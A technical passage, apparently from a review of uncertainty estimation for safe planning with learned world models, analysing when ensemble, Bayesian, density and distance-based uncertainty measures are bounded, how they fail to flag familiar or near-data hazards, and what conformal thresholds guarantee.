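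The predictive variance of Bayesian linear regression has no upper limit. If the model predicts wx and the slope w has variance v, the prediction has variance vx², which is a hundred times larger at x = 10 than at x = 1. With several features φ(x) and a weight covariance S, the variance is φ(x)ᵀSφ(x), and the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes that this term typically grows away from the data. The formula is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how widely the data spread in each direction. In an example from *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), a new point is at the same Euclidean distance from two training sets, but its Mahalanobis distance from the narrower set is more than three times larger.

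Measures based on density behave similarly. If the engineer fits a Gaussian density p to the training inputs, −log p is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. Half the squared distance is 50 at ten standard deviations and 5,000 at a hundred. Distance can also serve as the measure directly. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses the average distance to the nearest few training points, either between the inputs or between a network's internal features of them. Either version can grow without bound if the inputs or features it compares are unbounded.

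### Measures that stop at log K

Measures computed from the probabilities of K possible outcomes have an upper limit. Predictive entropy reaches its maximum, log K, when all K outcomes are equally likely. Mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy, is predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy. That average can't be negative, so mutual information is also at most log K. In natural logarithms, that limit is 0.69 for a tower that either stands or falls, and 6.9 for a classifier with a thousand classes.

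The number of models in an ensemble sets a second limit. Mutual information measures how much the outcome would reveal about which model is right, so it can't exceed the initial uncertainty about that, which is log M for M models. With five models, mutual information therefore can't exceed log 5, or about 1.61 nats, even if there are a thousand classes.

The same ceiling applies to ensembles that predict continuous quantities, if disagreement is measured as a divergence between the members' predicted distributions. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the information gain of such an ensemble as the Jensen-Shannon divergence among its members, which is a mutual information and so at most log M. Because this divergence has no closed form when the members predict Gaussians, *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018)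 replaced it with the Jensen-Rényi divergence of order 2, which does. Seo and colleagues use the Jensen-Rényi divergence in their safety filter.

The bound on the Jensen-Rényi divergence takes a few lines to prove. The order-2 Rényi entropy of a density p is H₂(p) = −log ∫p². For members with predicted densities f₁, …, f_M, the divergence is the entropy of the average density minus the average of the entropies:

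JRD = H₂((f₁ + … + f_M)/M) − (1/M) Σ H₂(fᵢ)

Write aᵢ for ∫fᵢ² and ā for the mean of the aᵢ. Squaring the average density gives M squared terms, which integrate to the aᵢ, and cross terms of the form ∫fᵢfⱼ. Densities are never negative, so neither are the cross terms, and dropping them leaves

∫((f₁ + … + f_M)/M)² ≥ Mā/M² = ā/M.

The entropy of the average is therefore at most log M − log ā. The average of the entropies is −(1/M) Σ log aᵢ. This is at least −log ā, because the mean of several logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the mean. Subtracting gives

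JRD ≤ log M,

which is 1.61 for the five-member ensembles that Seo and colleagues use for block plucking and Jenga, and 2.30 for the ten-member ensemble in their simulated car.

The measure gets close to its ceiling quickly. Suppose two members predict a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 each and means Δ apart. The divergence is log 2 − log(1 + exp(−Δ²/4)). It is 0.38 for Δ = 2, 0.675 for Δ = 4 and 0.693 for Δ = 100, whereas the variance of the two means is 2, 8 and 5,000. Once the means are more than about four standard deviations apart, the divergence is almost the same for a moderate disagreement as for an enormous one. If the members predict very little noise, the divergence gets close to its ceiling even when their means are almost equal. With standard deviations of 0.01, it is 0.675 for means only 0.04 apart.

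A filter with a threshold can tolerate a ceiling on the uncertainty measure, since the threshold only has to be below the ceiling. But there is little room for error in setting it. Raising the threshold by 0.3, which is 13% of the range between zero and the ceiling, made the simulated car's monitor miss more than half of the unsafe states.

### Why ReLU classifiers become certain far away

A ceiling on an uncertainty measure would matter less if the measure came close to it on unfamiliar inputs, but many classifiers become more confident on such inputs. Their units typically use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which keeps positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such a classifier becomes almost certain of one class when an input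 moves far enough out in almost any direction.

For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, and there are finitely many patterns. Scaling an input up (x, 2x, 3x and so on) moves it outward along a ray. A ray can't leave a convex region and re-enter it, so it changes region only finitely many times and then stays in one. From there on, each class score changes linearly with distance, and the gap between scores with different slopes grows without bound. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, then gives almost all the probability to the class with the largest slope.

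If the scores of two classes differ by 2δ at distance δ, the confidence is 88% at δ = 1, 98% at δ = 2 and 99.995% at δ = 5. The entropy falls towards zero as δ grows, when it should rise towards log 2. The proof requires that no two classes have exactly the same slopes within a region, which Hein and colleagues think is almost always true of a normally trained network. The argument applies whether or not the winning class is correct.

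Adjusting the output afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 10 only moves the point of 99.995% confidence from δ = 5 to δ = 50. Hein and colleagues trained the network to give low-confidence outputs on noise images, which also lowered its confidence on other unfamiliar images. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig later noted that this fix fails at large distances.

A different architecture avoids the problem. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points, with sharpness γ. Far from every bump all the scores are near zero, so the classes become equally likely. Hein and colleagues prove that each of the K probabilities is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

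r² ≥ (1/γ) log(α/log(1 + Kε)),

where α is the largest total difference between the bump heights of two classes. For γ = 1, α = 10 and two classes, the confidence is at most 55% at any distance above 2.2. Predictive entropy then approaches its ceiling as it should.

### Quadratic and cubic variance

A ReLU network can keep its architecture and still be less overconfident if it has a distribution over its weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over all the weights or only those in the last layer. The difference in class scores then has a mean m and a variance v, and a standard approximation gives the probability of the first class as

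p ≈ σ(m/√(1 + πv/8)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Far out along a ray, the mean grows in proportion to the distance δ, and the variance grows in proportion to δ² for the same reason as in linear regression. The square root in the denominator therefore also grows in proportion to δ, so the ratio approaches a constant.

Suppose the mean is 2δ and the variance is δ². The confidence is 84% at δ = 1, 92% at δ = 2 and 95.9% at δ = 10, and it approaches σ(2/√(π/8)), or about 96%. That limit is better than 100%, but the confidence still rises with distance when it should fall. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a general upper limit for the last-layer version, σ(‖μ‖/√(πs/8)), where μ is the mean of the weights and s is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance. An engineer can lower the limit by widening the distribution over the weights, but this also lowers confidence near the data. In the example,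 a variance of 25δ² lowers the far-away confidence to 65% but also lowers the confidence at δ = 1 from 84% to 65%.

In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig identify the finite number of ReLU features as the cause. A feature with its kink at c outputs x − c beyond the kink, so an independent random weight on it contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². A fixed number of features gives quadratic growth. If there are infinitely many, spaced evenly from 0 outward, an input that moves away keeps passing new kinks, and the total is

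∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3.

If the mean is 2δ and the variance is δ³, the confidence starts at 84% at δ = 1, as before, peaks at 88% near δ = 1.7, and then falls to 73% at δ = 10, 58% at δ = 100 and 52.5% at δ = 1,000. Its limit is 50%, or 1/K with K classes. The confidence converges slowly in this example, falling below 51% only when δ reaches about 6,400.

The extra variance is negligible near the data, so an engineer can add the infinite features to a trained network without changing its mean predictions. When Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up images of handwritten digits, the ordinary Bayesian network's confidence stayed well above the chance level of 10%, while the extended network's confidence fell to 10% at a small scaling factor. In detecting unfamiliar images at a true-positive rate of 95%, the extension cut the false-positive rate from 24.8% to 3.9% on the digits. On CIFAR-100, a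 set of small photographs in a hundred classes, the rate fell only from 69.5% to 65.8%, although the same guarantee holds there.

In both versions of the example, the variance of the score difference goes to infinity. The 96% comes only from its conversion to a probability. A planner that used this variance directly as U(g) would have an unbounded measure even with finitely many features, while entropy could never exceed log 2.

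### Ensembles of classifiers

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) extends the result of Hein and colleagues to ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It considers four measures as one coordinate of an input increases: the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across members, predictive entropy and mutual information. All four settle at fixed values because they depend only on the members' class probabilities, which eventually stop changing since each member is a ReLU classifier. The proof requires every class score in the final region to depend on the coordinate being increased.

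The theorem doesn't determine whether the fixed value is high or low. Suppose five classifiers predict whether a tower will stand, and each is certain about inputs far from the training data. If all five predict that it stands, the mutual information is 0. If three predict that it stands and two that it falls, the mutual information is 0.67, close to the ceiling of 0.69. The value depends on how the classifiers happened to extrapolate, and moving the input further away doesn't correct a misleading value. Ulmer and Cinà plotted the measures for a small two-class problem and found large open-ended regions of constant certainty far from any data. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, had fewer of these regions.

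Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the result extends to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a trained GELU network and found that its predictions diverge on both sides of the data, even though a single GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. This suggests that switching to a smoother function doesn't remove the cause of the problem, though it isn't a proof for classifiers.

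### Ensembles that predict numbers

A world model usually predicts numbers, such as the tower's lean or the next latent state, and has no softmax to flatten them. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the prediction of a very wide two-layer ReLU network quickly approaches a straight line along any ray from the origin. Each member i of an ensemble then predicts aᵢδ + bᵢ at distance δ, and the variance across members is

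Var(a)δ² + 2Cov(a, b)δ + Var(b).

The variance among an ensemble's ReLU networks grows without limit as δ increases, unless all their slopes are identical. Five members with equal intercepts and slopes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 have a variance of 0.025δ², which is 2.5 at δ = 10 and 250 at δ = 100. Monte Carlo dropout behaves the same way, since each random subset of units is also a ReLU network. Ordinary ensemble disagreement is therefore one of the few widely used measures that can grow without bound.

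The true error can grow much faster than the ensemble's standard deviation. If the real quantity is δ², the ensemble's mean prediction of 2δ is wrong by 80 at δ = 10, while the standard deviation across members is only 1.6. At δ = 100, the error is 9,800 and the standard deviation is 16. Proofs like *MOPO*'s require the uncertainty to be at least as large as the error, but here the shortfall grows with distance, even though both go to infinity. A finite gap could still be enough for a planner that only needs to avoid the goal.

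The growth also depends on the ensemble members having different slopes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement is computed without explicitly comparing a new input with the training inputs. The engineer has to check whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs.

*MOPO*'s own estimator, the largest noise level that any member predicts, is less predictable. Networks of this type often output the logarithm of the noise. If that output changes linearly by 0.1 per unit of distance, the predicted noise grows or shrinks by a factor of 22,000 over 100 units, depending on the sign of the slope. The largest value in the ensemble grows without bound if any member has a positive slope, and shrinks toward zero if all the slopes are negative, unless the engineer has capped the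 output.

### Bounded activations and normalised latent states

The spread of an ensemble's predictions can't grow without bound if a layer in each network limits the size of the numbers that pass through it. The tanh function, for example, keeps every output between −1 and 1. With tanh in the last hidden layer, a network's prediction can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of its final weights and bias, so the ensemble's predictions can differ only by a limited amount.

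Layer normalisation has a similar effect and is much more common in current networks. It subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the outputs by a thousand does not change the result. Far from the data, the normalised values depend only on the direction of the input. As the input moves further in any one direction, the prediction therefore levels off, and so does the disagreement between ensemble members. This argument assumes that no connection bypasses the normalisation.

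*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a stronger version for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. One layer-normalisation step anywhere in the network bounds the expected output at every input, however distant, and the bound depends only on the training data and the architecture. Without normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit. In the paper's experiments on sinusoidal, linear and quadratic data, ordinary networks continued in a straight line past the last data point, while normalised ones soon levelled off.

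Predictions can be more accurate when they level off. On proteins larger than any in the training data, the normalised networks explained about 50% of the variation in the target, against 31% for an ordinary network. Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, since a linear trend may really continue. In a planner, normalisation prevents wild predictions but also removes the growing disagreement that would have shown how far the model was from its training data.

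The Jenga robot has several of these limits. Seo and colleagues use layer normalisation in four of the five layers of each ensemble member. Part of the latent state consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. If each variable is coded as a single 1 among zeros, two states can be at most 8 apart in this part. The other 512 numbers come from a recurrent unit that in its standard form keeps each of them between −1 and 1. Under these two conditions, no two latent states can be more than about 46 apart, so a nearest-neighbour distance in this space is also bounded.

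Uncertainty measures that are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs often have an upper bound, which evidently doesn't prevent them from ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls deep ensembles the gold standard but also places three methods that need less computation, DUQ, DUE and DDU, in the top tier for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. DUQ compares an input's features with the centre of each class through a bell-shaped function, so its score lies between 0 and 1. DUE puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features, and with a stationary kernel its variance can't exceed the prior variance. DDU uses the density of the features, and the negative logarithm of that density is unbounded unless the features are bounded.

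Published plots of distance-awareness can hide whether an uncertainty measure has an upper limit. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) trained a small network on three clusters of points in a plane. The variance increased with distance from the clusters for Bayesian treatments of the last layer and of the whole network, and for SNGP, which replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The comparison rescales each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, which makes the shapes easy to compare but removes the information about whether any of them would keep growing.

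### Error bounds that grow with distance

Recent theory starts from the error and derives a measure that must grow. Suppose the true function f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the learned function f̂ by at most L̂. If τ is the training point nearest to x, then

|f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ |f(τ) − f̂(τ)| + (L + L̂)‖x − τ‖.

The right-hand side is distance-aware, can grow without bound, and is never smaller than the model's error, so it has the property that ensemble disagreement lacked in the quadratic example. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* calls this kind of estimator trivial. With L = L̂ = 2 and a perfect fit at τ, the bound is 4 at distance 1 and 40 at distance 10, even if the real error is tiny.

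*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) states the general problem as finding the largest deviation from the learned function at a new point, among all functions in an assumed class that fit the data to within a tolerance. A narrower class gives a tighter bound. The guarantee depends on the true function belonging to the class, which is an assumption that data can't confirm, like the norm bound B in the safe-exploration proofs.

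Measures that grow with distance can also be too high when the model extrapolates correctly. Rocha and colleagues trained models on a "radial chirp", a ripple pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that had recovered the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant test queries from the training data alone. Distance-based measures were highest on those queries, while ensembles of neural networks gave confident wrong answers. A safety check using the distance-based measures would therefore have stopped a planner even if it had learned the right rule. Relying on the ensembles' confidence would have let a planner act on a wrong rule.

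### Dangers close to the data

All these limits describe inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, but a planner's goals often can't be that far away. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values have a fixed range. If the Jenga robot's two cameras each produce 256 × 256 colour images with values between 0 and 1, any two observations are at most 627 apart. A photograph of a tower about to fall may be much closer than that to one of a stable tower. Kristiadi and colleagues likewise observe that OOD data are often close to the training data, where their cubic term is still small.

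Ensembles can also miss errors near their training data. In a synthetic example from *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025), all the ensemble members shared a systematic bias. The ensemble counted the resulting errors as noise, and its epistemic uncertainty stayed low. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) warns that disagreement among ensemble members can stay small even when a robot's observations contradict its world model's predictions.

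An uncertainty measure based on distance from the data can flag a danger close to the data only if it rises steeply with distance. In the Gaussian process example, an input 0.1 from the observation has a variance of 0.02, barely above the 0.01 at the observation. If the tower falls at that input, the variance gives almost no warning, regardless of its limit at infinity. Shortening the length scale from 1 to 0.05 raises the variance there to 0.98, but it also raises the variance to 0.98 for every safe pull that is 0.1 away from a practised one.

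## Why unsafe goals can be familiar and safe goals unfamiliar

An uncertainty measure could rise steeply with distance from the training data, never dip, and still let a planner choose an unsafe goal, because the training data may contain the danger. Whether a goal is familiar depends on the data. Whether it is safe depends on the constraint and on what happens in the real environment. The Jenga robot can meet every combination:

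| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A pull like those in the 480 successful attempts | A pull like those that toppled the tower in the 90 failed attempts |
| **Unfamiliar** | The same successful pull on blocks of a new colour | A pull that topples a tower twisted by a few degrees |

An uncertainty threshold correctly accepts the practised pull and refuses the twisted tower. But it also wrongly accepts the recorded collapses, which are unsafe but familiar, and refuses the newly coloured blocks, which are safe but unfamiliar. A better uncertainty measure won't correct these two mistakes, because both occur when the measure works as intended.

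### Recorded dangers have low uncertainty

The same evidence can raise a model's estimate of danger and reduce its epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a particular pull topples the tower, and starts by treating every value of p as equally likely. After n recorded pulls that all ended in collapse, Bayes' rule gives p a mean of (n + 1)/(n + 2) and a variance of (n + 1)/((n + 2)²(n + 3)). With no recordings, the predicted chance of collapse is 50% and the standard deviation of p is 0.29. After 8 collapses they are 90% and 0.09, and after 98 they are 99% and 0.01.

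*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows that this holds for a family of measures. It defines epistemic uncertainty as the loss a predictor could expect to avoid by learning the true probabilities of the outcomes. If only the true probabilities minimise the expected loss, this uncertainty is zero exactly when the predictor's belief has narrowed to a single set of probabilities. So a perfect measure goes to zero on a well-recorded collapse, although the divergence assumption requires it to go to infinity.

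That leaves only the value V(g) to protect the tower, and it does so only if the goal or reward penalizes a collapse. Recording more failures then makes a robot less safe if its planner relies on uncertainty alone.

### A separate model of harm

The usual repair is to train a second model that predicts harm directly. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe a planner called ITES that does this for subgoals. Its upper level picks a subgoal about ten steps ahead, and its lower level picks the movements to reach it. A cost model C takes the current state s and a proposed subgoal g and returns the probability that g is safe. The simulator labels every visited state as hazardous or not, and the cost model is a classifier trained on equal proportions of the two. Apart from a term that keeps subgoals close, the upper level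 initially maximises

Q(s, g) + βC(g, s),

where Q is the expected reward and β sets the weight of safety. More recordings of a danger now make the planner more likely to avoid it.

To train the cost model, someone has to define harm and label examples of it, which is easy in a simulator and harder on a real robot. The labels also have to cover the hazards. After 30,000 random steps in a simulated maze, the cost model recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent. Because it's a neural classifier, it may also misclassify, with high confidence, a hazard unlike any in its labels.

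A safe subgoal can also be a bad choice. When Gorbov and colleagues relied on the cost model alone, the upper level learned to propose safe places behind obstacles, which the lower level couldn't reach. They added an estimate of the total cost for the rest of the episode and trained the lower level to keep its imagined rollouts safe. Without that training, the robot could still break the constraint on its way to a safe subgoal.

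With the full ITES method, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal in a C-shaped maze in 88% of episodes. SafeDreamer, a strong competing method, never reached the goal. The robot using ITES spent an average of 15 steps per episode in the danger zone, against a limit of 25. However, the standard deviation was 17, which is too large for every value to have been between 0 and 25, so some runs or episodes must have exceeded the limit.

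ITES averages the predictions of an ensemble of world models but does not use their disagreement, so it has no specific defence against unfamiliar hazards. The Jenga filter, which Seo and colleagues call UNISafe, handles known and unfamiliar failures separately, so it covers both recorded collapses and the twisted tower, though it may still reject the newly coloured blocks.

### What the scores measure

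A filter of this kind still needs its uncertainty measure to recognise unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the common scores measure either how far an input's features (the network's internal description of it) lie from those of the training inputs, or how unsure a classifier is about which of its known labels applies. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different source from the training data.

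Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training didn't require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features largely coincided. A feature-distance score ranked dogs as less familiar than the training classes only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The opposite error occurs with photographs that contain several objects. More than one label is correct, so the classifier's output is uncertain even though such photographs are common in its training data.

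A better distance score helps only if the engineer knows which kinds of unfamiliar input to expect. Keeping only the most informative feature directions improved one distance score by more than ten percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made the score worse on others. Adding a class for "anything else" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice.

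They object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights, and the uncertainty vanishes everywhere, even for unfamiliar inputs. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images and approached the performance of an ordinary network.

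Bayesian linear regression shows how this affects a planner. Suppose the training inputs have a variance of 1 around zero and the noise variance is 1. After n observations, the slope has a variance of about 1/n, so the prediction at x has a variance of about x²/n. At x = 100, the prediction variance is about 100 after a hundred observations and 0.01 after a million. The variance grows without bound as x increases, but at any fixed x it goes to zero as n increases, even if the true relationship stops being linear just beyond the data. If the highest possible value exceeds the safe goal's value by 4, as in the earlier example, ruling out a goal at x = 100 takes a λ of about 0.04 with a hundred observations and about 400 with a million.

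This example also suggests a limit to the objection. The variance at x = 100 is always 10,000 times the variance at x = 1, so the ranking stays the same, and an engineer who isolates the epistemic part can rescale λ. But Li and colleagues plot the highest class probability, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the epistemic part counts for less as it shrinks. The effect of more data also depends on the model. In the earlier Gaussian process example, repeating the observation at 0 a million times would leave the variance at distance 3 at 0.9999, because the kernel gives the two points almost no correlation.

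Hofman and colleagues cite Li and colleagues as a caution but still find epistemic uncertainty useful. They trained ensembles on small photographs in ten classes and compared several uncertainty measures on other image collections. Mutual information did best, scoring an unfamiliar image higher than a familiar one about 86% of the time. They add that the result depends on the kind of unfamiliar image, and they recommend choosing a measure for each task. Li and colleagues accept that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks and that pre-training on many classes helps. Both groups accept that the scores often correlate with unfamiliarity, but neither gives a reason to expect this for every new kind of input, which the safety argument needs.

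### When detection can be learned at all

Could a better method recognise every kind of unfamiliar input after training on familiar data alone? Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that in general it could not. They call detection learnable if a method's error approaches that of the best available rule as familiar examples accumulate. This has to hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, and for any share α of unfamiliar inputs. A necessary condition is

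min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

where R_in is a rule's error on familiar inputs, R_out its error on unfamiliar ones and R_α its error on the mixture. Each minimum is over all available rules.

The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose half of the familiar inputs look identical to half of the unfamiliar ones. The right-hand side is still zero, because a rule that calls everything familiar makes no errors on familiar inputs, and a rule that calls everything unfamiliar makes none on unfamiliar inputs. But a single rule must give identical inputs the same label. Calling them familiar gives an error of α/2 on the mixture, and calling them unfamiliar gives (1 − α)/2. These errors are 5% and 45% if 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, and 45% and 5% if 90% are. The familiar data contain no information about α, so no method can reliably choose the better label.

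Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection isn't always learnable. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that it is learnable across all such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar negative results for methods that only have to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. A planner that penalises U(g) needs this kind of ranking.

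*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a more useful condition, showing that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The method calls an input familiar if it lies within τ of a recorded example. Under this condition, it never misses an unfamiliar input, and false alarms become rarer as recordings fill in the familiar region. Calling inputs familiar based on a threshold on nearest-neighbour distance therefore assumes a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a tower about to fall is within τ of a recorded stable one, the method calls it familiar. The theorem also concerns only familiarity, so even a perfect detector would accept the recorded collapses.

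### Density depends on the coordinates

Density scores also depend on how the engineer describes the inputs. Suppose x is how far the arm pushes a block, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every distance is equally common in the training data. The density is 1 everywhere, so U = −log p is 0 for every push. If the engineer records z = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x). A push of 0.1 then has a density of 5 and an uncertainty of −1.6, while a push of 0.9 has a density of 0.56 and an uncertainty of 0.6. Long pushes now look less familiar than short ones, although the training data contains the same pushes as before.

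In general, an invertible change of coordinates z = f(x) gives

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)/|f′(x)|,

with the determinant of the matrix of derivatives in place of f′ when there are several dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that some change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the points, even when the model knows the true density exactly. Fixing the overall distribution, as engineers do when they train an encoder to produce bell-shaped latent states, doesn't prevent this. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can exchange the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

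In their example, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels occupy a volume of colour space a thousand times smaller than the black ones, so both have the same density. White therefore gets a normal density score, and only a particular dark grey stands out, which a person looking at the image would hardly notice.

Dividing p by a background density solves the coordinate problem, because the factor |f′(x)| cancels. But the engineer then has to guess how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. Li and colleagues illustrate why the guess matters with an example in which familiar data are centred on 0 and unfamiliar data on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the familiar data ranks an unfamiliar point as less familiar than a familiar one about 86% of the time. Treating larger values as less familiar does better,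 at 92%, but only someone who knows that the unfamiliar data lie to the right would choose that rule.

### What the latent state leaves out

An invertible change of coordinates preserves all the information in a latent state, but an encoder can lose information by giving different situations the same latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied this loss in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block is placed at random in the maze, and it appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. A safety filter checks each action and brakes the ball if it rejects the action. Mootz and colleagues count an action as a hazard if it makes the ball hit the block or a wall, either immediately or while the ball is braking afterwards.

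Suppose two situations have the same latent state z, but an action u is safe in one and hazardous in the other. Any filter computed only from z and u, however it works, gives the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them.

Two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe recorded transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. Suppose one cell holds 50 safe transitions and no hazards, a second holds 30 safe transitions and 2 hazards, and a third holds 20 safe transitions and 8 hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse the second and third cells, which hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions. The overlap is therefore 50%, which is also the minimum share of safe transitions that any such filter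 must refuse. A filter that distinguishes cases within a cell can do better, and smaller cells generally give a lower overlap.

They compared three latent states. For each, they trained a classifier as the filter and set its threshold to accept about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in where the block stands, so that the same action is safe in one and a hazard in the other.

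| | World model trained without safety labels | World model trained with safety labels | Separate encoder trained only on safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached with the filter | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had kept almost no information about the block. Its filter accepted only 2% of all hazards, as intended, but 15% of those the block caused. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. UNISafe also trains its world model with safety labels, but it uses a different type of world model, so this result may not apply to it. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and wall collisions fell from 37% of episodes to 6%. With the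 other two filters, the ball hit walls in 1% of episodes or fewer, but the filters often stopped it before it made much progress. The evidence comes from one maze and one type of world model.

The proof also applies to uncertainty measures. If a safe and an unsafe situation share a latent state, any value the planner computes from that state is the same for both, including ensemble disagreement, density and nearest-neighbour distance. No choice of λ, threshold or ensemble size can therefore make the planner more uncertain about the unsafe situation than the safe one. In the maze, the ordinary world model gave the paired scenes slightly different latent states, but these were about 80,000 times closer together than those of unrelated hazard scenes. An uncertainty measure would have to be extremely sensitive to small changes in the latent state to give the paired scenes clearly different values.

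Information lost in encoding can also keep unfamiliar dangers from being detected. If the encoder drops a kind of obstacle that was absent from its training data, the latent state looks like that of a clear corridor. Clear corridors are familiar, so the ensemble's predictions agree and the uncertainty stays low. A measure computed from the camera images can recover what the world model's encoder dropped, as the separate safety encoder did with the block, but not what the cameras never captured, such as a crack on the far side of a Jenga block.

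## What a threshold set by conformal prediction guarantees

Someone has to choose the uncertainty threshold above which a planner refuses a goal. A common way to choose it is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. It uses held-out data to set a threshold that gives a chosen error rate on new data of the same kind, even if the uncertainty measure is poor. Seo and colleagues calibrate the Jenga filter with a version of it, and KnowNo uses it to decide which candidate actions remain plausible.

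### The 90th smallest of 99 scores

Split conformal prediction, the simplest version, starts after the model is trained. The engineer takes 99 trajectories not used in training and scores each one, for example by its highest uncertainty at any step. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the threshold for an error rate α and n scores as the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 10% and n = 99, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, since 0.9 × 100 = 90. The planner accepts a new trajectory if its score is no higher than the threshold.

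The proof assumes that the new trajectory and the other 99 are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the model is.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For any one set of 99, the true error rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky engineer could end up with 14%.

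Guaranteeing a low error rate takes a lot of calibration data. The threshold is finite only if n is at least 1/α − 1. With 99 scores and α = 0.5%, the threshold would be the 100th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the threshold is infinite. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, argue that robots working among people need error rates below one in a hundred million for each ten-second plan, because a rate of one in a thousand would mean a safety violation about every three hours. To guarantee one in a hundred million, conformal prediction would need about a hundred million calibration trajectories.

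### False alarms and missed detections

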